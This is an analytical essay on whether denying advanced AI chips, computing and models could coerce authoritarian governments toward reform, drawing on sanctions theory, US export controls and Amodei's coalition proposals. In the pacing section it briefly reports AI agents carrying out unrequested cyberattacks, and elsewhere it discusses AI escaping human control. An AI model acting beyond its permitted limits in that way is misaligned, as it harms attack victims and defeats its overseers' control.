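# Whether denying advanced AI can coerce authoritarian governments toward political change

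## What it means to use AI access as leverage

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised chips. A small group of companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea design those chips, make them, or build the machines that make them. Since 2022 the United States has used this position to limit what China can buy. Its export controls ban or require a licence for the sale of listed goods, software or services to listed countries or users. Some AI company leaders and policy analysts want democracies to go further by withholding the most capable AI from authoritarian governments and sharing its benefits with states that accept political terms.

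An authoritarian government is one that its citizens cannot remove through free and fair elections, whether a party, an army, a monarch or a single leader runs it. Political change in such a country can mean anything from freeing a few prisoners to the fall of the ruler. Foreign governments could control access to AI to try to bring about such change, to slow a rival's AI industry, or to win a trade concession. Whether this could work is a separate question for each goal, though public debate often treats them as one.

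### Denial, coercion and inducement

Denial means keeping a good from a government to make it weaker or slower, whatever it then decides to do. Coercion means trying to change what another government does by threatening or imposing a penalty and offering to lift it. Writers on sanctions call the government that applies the pressure the "sender" and the one under pressure the "target".

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book on military power, the economist Thomas Schelling made a similar distinction within armed force, between brute force and coercion. Brute force works against an enemy's strength and needs no decision from the enemy, while coercion works on the enemy's wants and fears. The victim of coercion therefore has to know what the coercer wants and believe that the pain will stop if he complies. In *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military officers,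 Biddle (2020) concludes that even very powerful states find coercion hard because it leaves the outcome up to the target.

A government can use export controls on chips to slow a rival or to press it to reform, and the measure of success depends on the aim. Schelling illustrates the difference with a jail. If the jail is meant to keep criminals out of mischief by confining them, success is the number behind bars, but if it is meant to frighten people out of crime, success is how few the authorities have to lock up. Similarly, a government that wants a slower rival counts the chips that its rival never received, while one that wants reform hopes the rival will change so that sales can resume.

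Inducement means promising a benefit in return for a change in conduct. It is usually called conditionality when the promise ties membership, trade or aid to stated political requirements. Inducements can be hard to tell apart from threats. David Baldwin's 1971 paper *The Power of Positive Sanctions* argues that the difference lies in what the target already expected. "No bonus unless you work hard" is a threat the day before the customary Christmas bonus, when workers are counting on the money, and a promise the day after. By the same reasoning, refusing to supply frontier chips takes away something expected from a country with a half-built data centre, but not from a country that never counted on getting them. Expectations also change over time. After a few years of generous supply, the sender can threaten to cut it off, and after a few years of a ban, an offer to lift it looks like a gift.

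### One chip ban, three purposes

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of high-end chips and the equipment for making them. The rules also covered products made outside the United States. The legal note *United States Announces Export Controls* explains that every high-end chip in the world is directly or indirectly connected to the United States, and that China had no domestic substitute of equal quality.

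The stated purpose of the October 2022 chip controls was to deny China technology. A month earlier, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, had dropped the policy of staying a couple of generations ahead and said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. CSIS's *Seismic Shift*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, read the October rules as an effort to slow Chinese development dramatically, if not freeze it. Kilcrease (2026), in *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, a comparison of twenty American pressure campaigns, finds that technology denial is "generally not meant to be coercive". Washington did not expect the controls to make China stop seeking military advantage, and it never made easing them conditional on Chinese conduct. Key Biden officials thought that American policy could not change China at all.

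If Washington had offered to resume sales once Chinese firms stopped supplying microelectronics to Russia's arms makers, the same ban would have become coercion over a limited policy. Beijing could have complied and gone on ruling as before. Pressure of this kind sometimes works, and authoritarian governments use it too. Kilcrease recounts that in autumn 2025 China retaliated against a planned expansion of US export controls by restricting exports of rare earths, which are used in products from consumer goods to fighter jets, and the United States paused the expansion.

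Suppose instead that the condition had been competitive elections. The chips and the customs officers would be the same, but the ruling party could now lose power by complying. It may well see slower AI development as the smaller loss.

Success at denying a country technology therefore tells us little about whether denial can coerce political change. Kilcrease rates the AI and chip controls a success, at least on short-term and narrow measures, because China has not replicated the controlled technologies and would probably need more than a decade to replace the most advanced chipmaking machines with its own. Those measures don't cover how China is ruled. The same study rates the US embargo on Cuba a failure because it did not achieve its main aim of removing the Castro government, even though it helped to depress Cuban living standards for decades.

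The two aims also require conflicting designs, because denial works best when it looks permanent, but coercion requires the target to believe that the restrictions will end if it complies. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, calls this the commitment problem: a target that expects sanctions to continue whatever it does has no reason to comply, and will spend its effort on adaptation and evasion instead. Iacoviello sees little prospect that Washington will lift its limits on chipmaking technology, whatever Beijing changes. Denial also cannot produce a free election on its own. Schelling wrote that "brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration," and an election needs the collaboration of the people who run the courts, the police and the polling stations.

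Denial could also lead to political change without a bargain, by weakening a government so much that its own people or elite remove it. The Cuban embargo began with that hope. A more modest aim is to limit repression. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy essay from the American developer of the Claude models, argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers and that powerful AI may end that dependence. If so, keeping AI from such a government would preserve a limit on its power. That could matter a great deal to the people living under it, but it would prevent a change for the worse rather than bring about reform.

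### A ladder of demands

"Political change" covers demands that differ enormously in what they cost a ruler and in how well outsiders can check compliance. From the least costly to the most, roughly:

1. Release of political prisoners. This is a single visible act. The ruler keeps every instrument of control, including the power to arrest the same people again.
2. Limits on AI surveillance. The ruler gives up a tool, but outsiders can hardly verify it, since the software runs on the state's own computers.
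3. Freer information. Anyone can test whether a blocked website opens. The danger to the ruler is that critics can find one another and organise.
4. Competitive elections. These put the ruler's office at stake on a known date.
5. Departure of the ruler. Little remains to bargain over except exile, money and immunity from prosecution.

This order of demands will not hold everywhere. A monarch who never stands for election may find a contested vote for a weak parliament easier to accept than an uncensored press. The coercer and the target may also rank the demands differently. Biddle warns that a stake that looks limited to the coercer may not look limited to the target, and gives the American attempt to coerce North Vietnam as the example. A foreign ministry might regard an end to censorship as a moderate request, but a party that relies on censorship to stay in office would not.

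The size of the demand seems to affect whether it is met. Kilcrease contrasts Iran with Venezuela. The talks with Iran before 2015 sought a narrow nuclear deal and produced one. The offer of sanctions relief to Venezuela was meant to secure a full transfer of power, but President Nicolás Maduro's government negotiated, took some relief, disqualified leading opponents and then ran a fraudulent election.

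Records of past sanctions only partly match these rungs. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, describe the Global Sanctions Database, which sorts cases under nine officially stated objectives, including defending human rights, promoting democracy, changing a specific policy and destabilising a regime. Demands to free prisoners and to dismantle a surveillance system could both be classed under human rights, even though a government could free prisoners in an afternoon, while dismantling the system would reshape its police force. Felbermayr and colleagues add that public statements may not reveal what policymakers want.

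### What a sender can withhold

"Access to AI" also covers several things, which differ in who controls them and whether a sender can withdraw them. These differences matter because the credibility of a threat to cut off access depends on the sender's ability to carry it out.

| What the sender withholds | Who controls it | Can the sender take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Dutch, Japanese and American firms and their governments | Not the machine, but parts, repairs and software updates can stop |
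| Chips | Mostly American designers and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, under US rules | Not after delivery, though the chips age and newer ones can stay out of reach |
| Rented computing | Cloud companies and data-centre owners, under the law of several countries | Yes, quickly, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained |
| Hosted models | The developer, which runs the model on computers it owns or rents | Yes, by closing accounts |
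| Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run | No one, after release | No |
| Finished benefits, such as new medicines | Manufacturers, patent holders and regulators | Future supplies, yes; cures and published knowledge, no |

Democracies have the most leverage at the top of the table, but no government has it alone. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require, and Washington needed persuasion and implied threats to get the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. The United States has a stronger legal tool for chips, the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that foreign factories make with American equipment or software. As Kilcrease notes, one such rule bars TSMC from making advanced AI chips that Chinese firms have designed.

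Access is harder to control further down the supply chain. In May 2026 Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter rules, pointed out that US export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. It cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Developers can refuse to serve a country's users, but Chinese laboratories have opened thousands of false accounts on American models and trained their own systems on the answers, a practice known as distillation. A developer can withhold future open-weight models but cannot recall those it has already published, and many open-weight models come from Chinese laboratories.

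A government that withheld an AI-designed cancer drug to make another country hold elections would abandon the principle that sanctions should spare medicine, and it would hurt patients long before it put pressure on the ruler. The United States formally exempts food and medicine from its embargo on Cuba, although licensing rules make them hard to import, and it left both out of its broad export bans on Russia's military.

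A good is best suited to coercion when the target needs it every day and the sender can cut it off and restore it. Hosted models and rented computing come closest. But a government that fears being cut off has good reason not to become dependent, and Kilcrease describes Beijing as intent on weaning itself off American technology even after Washington eased some chip sales. Leverage ultimately depends on the replacement share, which is the part of the denied benefit that the target obtains anyway, by evasion, from other suppliers or by making it at home.

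### Three kinds of target

China builds models close to the frontier. Anthropic describes it as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories competing at that level, and in May 2026 put the American lead at several months or more. China's weakness is compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. According to one analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei was expected to produce 4 per cent as much compute as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026. A cut-off would therefore deprive China of the difference between the best models and its own, which is worth much less than the whole value of AI. China can also retaliate, as the rare-earths episode showed. Even Anthropic's list of what a commanding lead might secure from Beijing includes cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, but not domestic reform.

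The Gulf monarchies, especially the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, have money and energy and host large data centres that depend on American chips. By Baldwin's reasoning, they are more exposed to a threat than China is because they have planned around continued supply. But they are also American partners. If the United States cut them off, its companies would lose customers, investment and sites, and Chinese suppliers would welcome the chance to take over the business.

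Poorer or isolated autocracies neither build frontier models nor host much computing, so denial takes little from them today. Some are already under almost every sanction available. Felbermayr and colleagues count 17 cases in 2023, including North Korea and Afghanistan, in which essentially all other countries had sanctions on the target. A government seeking leverage could offer such places the finished benefits of AI in medicine, farming or schooling, which makes inducement the more natural tool. Downloadable models and cheap Chinese services would compete with the offer.

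### Why the evidence is indirect

No government has yet made an authoritarian ruler's access to advanced AI conditional on political reform and kept that condition in place long enough to see the result. Washington attached no political demand to its chip controls on China, so they don't test this kind of coercion. Neither China's failure to liberalise nor its shortage of chips is evidence of whether it works.

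The large datasets cannot fill the gap by themselves. The Global Sanctions Database covers 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023, but it has no detail on sectors or products, so researchers cannot use it to identify cases in which the sender withheld a technology. Counting only imposed sanctions also makes economic pressure look weaker than it is. Iacoviello notes that large countries have often got their way with a threat alone, which leaves the hardest cases to be recorded as sanctions.

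Proposals to use AI access as leverage have to be judged by comparison with past cases, each of which resembles them in only some respects. Cold War controls on trade with the Soviet bloc withheld advanced technology, but mainly to weaken an adversary's military. The campaigns against South Africa and Venezuela did demand political change, but they mostly withheld trade, finance and oil revenue. Anthropic expects transformative AI, which it likens to a "country of geniuses in a data center", to have arrived by 2028. If that is right, these cases may lead us to underestimate both how much a ruler would lose by going without AI and how much a ruler would spend to get it some other way.

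## What the proposals ask for and how critics answer

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known proposal to trade access to AI for political terms. He touched on the subject in six essays between October 2024 and November 2026, and his terms changed considerably. Other writers want more than he does, or much less, but few of them ask an authoritarian government to change how it rules at home.

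### The original bargain

Amodei set out the bargain in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Corr (2025), in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, quotes the main passages. Amodei saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself. American policymakers had once expected free trade to liberalise China, but it didn't. The internet had probably helped autocrats by giving them better tools for propaganda and surveillance. Democracies would therefore have to bring about the result they wanted.

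In Amodei's proposal, democracies would start by forming a coalition and securing a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. The coalition would turn that lead into military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. It would also offer AI's benefits, the carrot, to a growing group of countries that agreed to support its strategy for promoting democracy. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme to share civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would be better off accepting the same offer and agreeing to "give up competing with democracies" in return for all the benefits and no war against a stronger opponent.

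Neither group has to hold an election. A monarchy could support the promotion of democracy abroad while allowing none at home, and a one-party state could give up its military ambitions and still censor its newspapers. These are large demands on foreign policy, but they aren't on the ladder of domestic demands. The plan also relies on much more than access to AI, so if a government gave in while facing a superior army, it would be hard to tell how much the offer of new medicines had contributed.

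The plan sought political change by a different route, without bargaining with the ruler. As Corr reads it, AI would defeat censorship, people living under autocracies would learn more about democracy, and they would press for reform themselves.

Corr, a political scientist who publishes the *Journal of Political Risk*, goes further. He proposes that the coalition offer China AI-enhanced civilian goods and services if Beijing stops its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. In his scenario, AI then breaks through the censorship, and Chinese citizens build a movement strong enough to win democratic reform. He adds that if AI's benefits are as large as some people expect, the coalition could also ask for democratic reforms directly without demanding much more, and rulers might lift censorship voluntarily to get those benefits.

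Corr's argument is weakest where it assumes that a large enough benefit would persuade a ruler to give up office to get it. Cures for disease would mostly help the population, while the ruler would be the one to lose power. A ruler might still want the cures for his own family, or fear a public that knew what it was missing, but Corr doesn't argue this. The plan also gives Beijing a good reason to refuse the first deal, because Beijing can read in a public journal that the goods it receives for leaving Taiwan alone are a prelude to technology that will bring down its censorship. Finally, the plan requires democracies to have a monopoly on the most powerful AI, which they did not have in 2026, when Chinese laboratories trailed American ones by months.

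### How Amodei's terms changed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Amodei responded with *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which defended the chip controls and called for stronger ones. He wrote that the goal was to keep authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, not to deny them AI's benefits in science and medicine. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, then interviewed him about the tension between supporting export controls and believing that AI will make human life better everywhere.

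The assurance about medicine is humane, but it removes much of the incentive to accept the coalition's terms. If Chinese hospitals will get AI-designed drugs whatever Beijing does, nobody can offer Beijing those drugs in return for anything. One way to reconcile the two essays is to share finished goods with everyone but reserve chips, equipment and perhaps the best models for countries that accept the terms. But the coalition would then be bargaining mainly with things that have military uses, which it would be least willing to give to a former adversary.

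A year later, Amodei based his argument mainly on the dangers of AI. *The Adolescence of Technology* listed five risks of powerful AI, including that a dictator or a rogue company could use it to gain decisive power over the world. His case against selling chips to China rested on timing. As SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, he put China several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity. He thought the critical period for building powerful AI would probably fall within those years, so he saw "no reason to give a giant boost" to Chinese industry in the meantime. This is an argument for denial, which suggests roughly when a ban might stop mattering but includes no condition for Beijing to meet.

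The same essay contains a more aggressive idea. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Amodei wanted democracies to be able to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Subversion could produce political change without the ruler's consent. It also makes bargains harder to reach, because a ruler who expects foreign governments to undermine him anyway gains little by making concessions.

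Anthropic's own approach has been denial. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a US Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In September 2025, Anthropic had extended its block on users in China to companies anywhere in the world controlled by owners based there. Because the rule depends on ownership, a Chinese-owned firm can't regain access by behaving better.

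In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* brought back conditions for access. It proposed a coalition whose members would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. Members would also defend one another, coordinate safety rules and speed up each other's access to AI-enabled drugs. In return, they would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards similar to those he recommended for the United States. Democracies would join first, followed by countries that were "less naturally aligned" but prepared to meet the standards. He hoped the whole world would eventually join. If it didn't, the coalition would be in the best position to contain and outcompete the regimes that stayed committed to repression.

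So countries that want to join face conditionality, and the rest face denial. How much political change would the coalition demand from an authoritarian applicant? Amodei wrote that each nation would retain full authority over its own affairs, which suggests very little. But his safeguards for the United States include:

- a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home;
- an end to the government's bulk use of personal data bought from private companies;
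- a right for anyone facing adverse government action to use AI as capable as the government's own;
- autonomous weapons that respond to court orders and legislative oversight.

Most of these safeguards assume courts that can rule against the government. Where the ruler appoints and dismisses the judges, a weapon bound by court rulings is in practice under the ruler's control. The coalition could accept such safeguards on paper, and a Gulf monarchy might then join without changing much. Or it could insist on independent courts, which would be a deep political reform and hard to reconcile with a state's full authority over its own affairs. Amodei does not say who would judge compliance, or what would happen to a member that broke the rules after receiving the chips.

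### What the "pacing" essays add on China

The next two essays were mainly about slowing AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for doing so: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating a slower pace among democracies, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

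Amodei wanted China to cooperate and also to fall further behind. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes him as saying that any slowdown by American companies must be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. To lengthen the lead, Amodei asked the US government to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling, remote use of data centres abroad and unauthorised distillation. He believed these measures could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

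Denial's new purpose here is to give American companies time to make their systems safer. They can spend each month that China falls behind on this work without losing first place. China's domestic politics play no part in this argument.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) summed up the international step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Under that approach, Beijing could not get chips by signing a safety agreement, let alone by releasing dissidents, so cooperation would have to rest on a shared fear of accidents and misuse. That fear can be enough for narrow agreements. Shultz reports that Amodei told CBS News the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons for terrorists. In the November essay, Amodei also praised White House steps towards a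 hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

The six essays set out a roughly consistent foreign policy, in which every country gets the medicines, only coalition members get the chips, and Washington talks to Beijing about dangers that threaten both. Their account of how an authoritarian country becomes freer is much less consistent. In 2024 Amodei expected isolation to lead the worst adversaries to accept a bargain. By 2026 he still hoped they would join, but he was planning for the possibility that they never would.

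### Deals that leave the political system alone

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic hopes for leverage over Beijing that depends on the size of the American lead in AI. None of that leverage is aimed at domestic reform. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they close the gaps in export controls and stop distillation. A lead would make the United States a more attractive partner, and a larger coalition would enlarge the market for American AI and extend the lead. Anthropic calls a lead a prerequisite for "favorable terms with authoritarian states" and argues that safety talks with China also go best when the American lead is large.

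In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think Washington should be prepared to threaten China with throttling, and to give up throttling in exchange for a deal in which both countries slow down. This is coercion, but the ruling party could give in and survive, because it would have to restrain China's AI laboratories but could leave its prisons, censors and courts as they were.

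The two sides disagree about how China would see an American lead. Anthropic expects a large lead to make China more willing to cooperate. Goldstein and Salib think China will refuse a deal that makes the lead permanent. Both could be right if the United States used a temporary lead to negotiate an agreement that later let China catch up. But China would have to believe an American promise to give up the lead, and that promise is hard to reconcile with Amodei's hope of widening the gap during the years that matter most.

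Other proposals are more modest. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended replacing the Biden administration's rule on worldwide chip exports with a system of country tiers. It wanted to treat partners such as India, Israel and Poland better, and to use chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) favoured a dialogue in which the two governments would define their urgent safety concerns and share research. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, wanted something between containment and full cooperation, and warned that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade.

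Amodei wants to keep the controls out of negotiations, but it isn't clear that the US government does. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American policy as between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and called a middle path more likely than either. A transactional government could offer chips in return for concessions, but it would want many things from Beijing besides political reform, and most of them are easier to get.

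### Would a lead be usable?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked Amodei's 2024 plan soon after it appeared. Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, called the strategy an "entente", a term for an alliance. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that the strategy is against American national security interests, whatever one thinks of its ethics. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental work. His main argument is that companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the winner of a race would get a system it could not control. He proposes that the United States and China each impose safety standards on their own companies, out of self-interest, and develop narrower AI tools that people can control.

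If Tegmark is right, the entente can use neither threats nor rewards, because both depend on AI that does what the coalition wants. Amodei replied in *The Adolescence of Technology* without naming Tegmark. He accepts that there is a real risk of AI acting against its makers' intentions, but he disagrees that this is inevitable, or even probable from first principles. By September 2026 he had moved somewhat closer to Tegmark by calling for slower progress, but he still thinks that a general pause is infeasible and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. They now disagree mostly about whether a lead of a year or two gives enough time to solve the control problem.

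Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds the same difficulty in the September essay. He argues that Amodei warns AI could escape human control but writes about China as if the same systems will keep obeying governments. This criticism is not quite fair, because Amodei expects Chinese projects to risk losing control of their AI and fears Chinese military dominance only if they keep control. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks what "lead" means. The United States might have the best model while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. China would then give up less by refusing the coalition's terms than a comparison of the two countries' best models suggests.

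He also worries that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it has little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might act against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. Anthropic expects the opposite, that an overwhelming lead would deter aggression. The two predictions may apply to different periods, since deterrence is most plausible once the lead is secure and the temptation to strike comes earlier. Any plan to coerce Beijing from a position of strength would first have to get through that earlier period.

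### The reply from Beijing

Press accounts conflict on how China responded to the September essay. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's commerce ministry had called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". But Stan's source for the remark, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), describes a ministry statement issued days before the essay came out, in response to American accusations of distillation. The clearest reply to Amodei himself came from three Chinese experts whom the state-run newspaper interviewed.

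Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, called Amodei's argument contradictory because he accepts that pacing will require China's cooperation but wants to slow China's AI and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic faced growing competition from Chinese open models and wanted to protect its advantage. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI in robots at a Shenzhen institute and used to work with Amodei, argued that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its valuation.

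Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese rivals were excluded, but a policy can be sound even when its author profits from it. Amodei has also asked for rules that would bind his own company, including outside tests and a government power to block dangerous models. Xiang's objection is harder to answer. The position is not contradictory, since rivals can cooperate on accidents while competing on everything else, but it is a poor offer. China would be agreeing to slow down as part of a plan whose author hopes it will end up further behind, and Goldstein and Salib expect Beijing to refuse that sort of deal.

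The three experts were objecting to a plan to slow China's AI industry, not to a demand for free elections or an uncensored press. Their reaction is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a political condition, though there is little reason to expect a more favorable response.

### Does hostile language close off negotiation?

Several critics think Amodei's language defeats his purpose. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, argues that it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei labelled it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study which found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public more resistant to cooperating with them against common threats, but concedes that the study did not look at decision-makers. Shultz objects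 to a company founder giving diplomatic advice at all, especially advice that inflames relations with the country Washington most needs to work with on AI safety.

The events of that month only partly support the critics. Shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement on AI, but the visit produced steps towards an incident hotline, which Amodei later praised. This suggests that harsh words from a chief executive don't stop governments from making modest arrangements that both want. It is little evidence about bigger concessions, where a leader would have to explain to colleagues why he gave in to a hostile foreigner.

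The language may also reach fewer Chinese readers than its critics assume. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a nearly complete Chinese translation of *The Adolescence of Technology* that a financial news service published. The translation left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat, but kept the general argument about authoritarian misuse. Cuts like this soften the insult, but they also hinder any strategy that relies on a foreign offer reaching the public, since citizens can't press their government to accept terms they never hear about.

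A deeper problem is that people in China may not trust the offer. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu fears a future in which a few companies control the most advanced AI and everyone else has only weak versions. He wants frontier AI to be open and cheap, does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it, and especially does not want Anthropic in control. One researcher's post can't represent Chinese opinion, but it shows how a promise to share the benefits can sound to someone in China.

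The offer also has to appeal to countries outside the rivalry. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, objects that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies at a time when an American president had invaded one sovereign country and was trying to starve another into submission. American conduct doesn't excuse repression elsewhere. But Amodei's coalition grows only if other governments believe that its terms are about repression and won't shift with Washington's interests, and American behaviour affects how many of them will.

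### Who asks for what

Corr alone asks outright for a change that could cost a ruler his office.

| Who asks | Of whom | For what | In return for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | Other countries, and finally the adversaries | Support for promoting democracy; from adversaries, an end to competing with democracies | AI's benefits, and no war with a stronger coalition |
| Corr | China | An end to aggression, then democratic reform | AI-enhanced goods and services |
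| Amodei, June 2026 | Any country that wants to join | No AI-powered repression, plus shared safety rules | Chips, equipment, defence and faster access to AI's benefits |
| Amodei, September and November 2026 | China | Coordination on AI safety | Lower shared risk, with export controls left in place |
| Anthropic | China | Cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade | Not specified |
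| Goldstein and Salib | China | A mutual slowdown in AI | No throttling by the United States |
| Carnegie Endowment | Swing states | Deals that serve American interests | Chips |

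## When bargaining theory says a government would give in

An offer of AI access might persuade a ruler to free a few prisoners but fall far short of persuading him to hold a free election. He can arrest the prisoners again next month, but the election could remove him from office. Economists and political scientists have studied such bargains for decades, usually in cases involving trade, aid or military force. Much of their work examines how a ruler compares giving in with refusing.

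### The ruler's choice

Five quantities go into the comparison:

- D is what full access to the sender's AI is worth to the ruler.
- s is the replacement share, the fraction of D that he gets anyway.
- q is the chance that the sender delivers the promised access and keeps delivering it.
- V is what staying in power is worth to him.
- R is the risk of losing power that complying adds to whatever risk he already runs.

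If the ruler refuses, he gets sD from smugglers, other suppliers and his own industry, and his hold on power stays as it was. If he complies, he gets the whole of D when the sender keeps its word and falls back on sD when it doesn't, which averages qD + (1 − q)sD. He could have had sD without conceding anything, so his expected gain is the difference, q(1 − s)D. His expected loss is RV. He therefore complies only if

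q(1 − s)D > RV

The left side contains the three things that Iacoviello thinks determine whether sanctions succeed: the cost to the target, a credible promise to lift them, and the target's lack of substitutes. The right side distinguishes political change from most other demands. R is usually close to zero for a government that lowers a tariff or signs an agreement on AI accidents, so almost any worthwhile offer is enough.

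Nobody has measured these quantities for a real ruler, so the numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 100 and full access at 40. He can replace half of what the sender withholds (s = 0.5) and sees a 60 per cent chance that the sender will keep its promise (q = 0.6), so his expected gain from giving in is 0.6 × 0.5 × 40, or 12. He would agree to release prisoners if that added a 1 per cent risk of losing power, an expected loss of 1, but would refuse to hold a competitive election if that added a 50 per cent risk, an expected loss of 50.

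If the sender stopped every smuggler and rival supplier (s = 0) and won the ruler's complete trust (q = 1), the ruler's gain would rise to 40, still short of 50. This would raise the highest risk he would accept from 12 per cent to 40 per cent. He might then accept a freer press or an elected parliament with few powers, but not an even chance of losing office.

The inequality makes coercion look easier than it is in one respect, because it counts the benefits of access in full even if the ruler falls. A deposed ruler would probably receive none of them. If he is otherwise secure and counts only what he enjoys in office, access has to be worth more than 100, rather than the 50 in the simple version, before he accepts a 50 per cent risk of losing office, even with no substitutes and complete trust.

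Refusing can also be dangerous for the ruler, which helps the sender. *Targeted Sanctions Against Authoritarian Elites* (Wong, Grauvogel and Marinov 2026) models an elite whose members can fight for the ruler, walk away or stage a coup. If losing AI access turned generals or business families against him, complying would add less risk compared with refusing, and he might give in with very little inducement.

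### Making someone act

A threat meant to make a ruler reform is harder to enforce than one meant to stop him from doing something. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of his 1966 book, Schelling calls the first kind "compellence", as opposed to deterrence. A driver who parks across a road deters others from using it, because they would have to choose to crash into him. To make him move, another driver has to approach so fast that only the parked driver can prevent the collision.

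Compellence also needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply but not enough to make compliance unnecessary. Such a deadline is hard to set when the demand is for elections. Legalising parties and setting up an honest count could easily take a year, and the ruler's own chipmakers can use that year to increase the share of foreign AI he can replace.

Schelling does give an example of a supply cut-off that worked. In 1945 French troops under Charles de Gaulle occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley, and the French gave way. They depended entirely on those supplies, so s was about zero. They were also dealing with an ally, and giving up the valley was unlikely to cost de Gaulle his position. AI access is fairly similar to those supplies, but the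 demand would be very different, because free elections could remove an authoritarian government from power.

Schelling also argues that "any coercive threat requires corresponding assurances" that compliance will end the pressure. In deterrence, the target sees this assurance confirmed every day that it stays put and nothing happens. In compellence, a target told to "move back a mile" has to believe that the sender won't then demand a second mile, and only a long record of kept promises can show that.

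Political reform has no obvious end point. A government that has obtained the release of prisoners may go on to ask for a free press, and then for elections. A ruler therefore doubts, with any offer, both whether the access will arrive (q) and whether the demands will stop, which affects R.

### Fear of the next demand

Doubt about future demands is central to the work of the political scientist Daniel Drezner. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) contrasts two cases from the early 1990s. Sanctions on Iraq had more international cooperation than any earlier campaign and cost the country about half its pre-war national product, but Saddam Hussein still would not leave Kuwait. The United States, acting alone, withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel until it froze new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the 1992 election, and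 his successor agreed to the freeze.

Drezner attributes the difference to how much future conflict each side expected. A government that concedes to an adversary hands over something valuable and shows that it yields to pressure, and the adversary can use both against it in the next dispute. A government that concedes to an ally has less to fear. He therefore predicts a paradox in which senders are keenest to coerce adversaries but get more from allies. Where sanctions would hurt the target far more than the sender, he expects significant concessions from allies and moderate ones from adversaries. Where the difference in harm is small, he expects adversaries to make only minor concessions.

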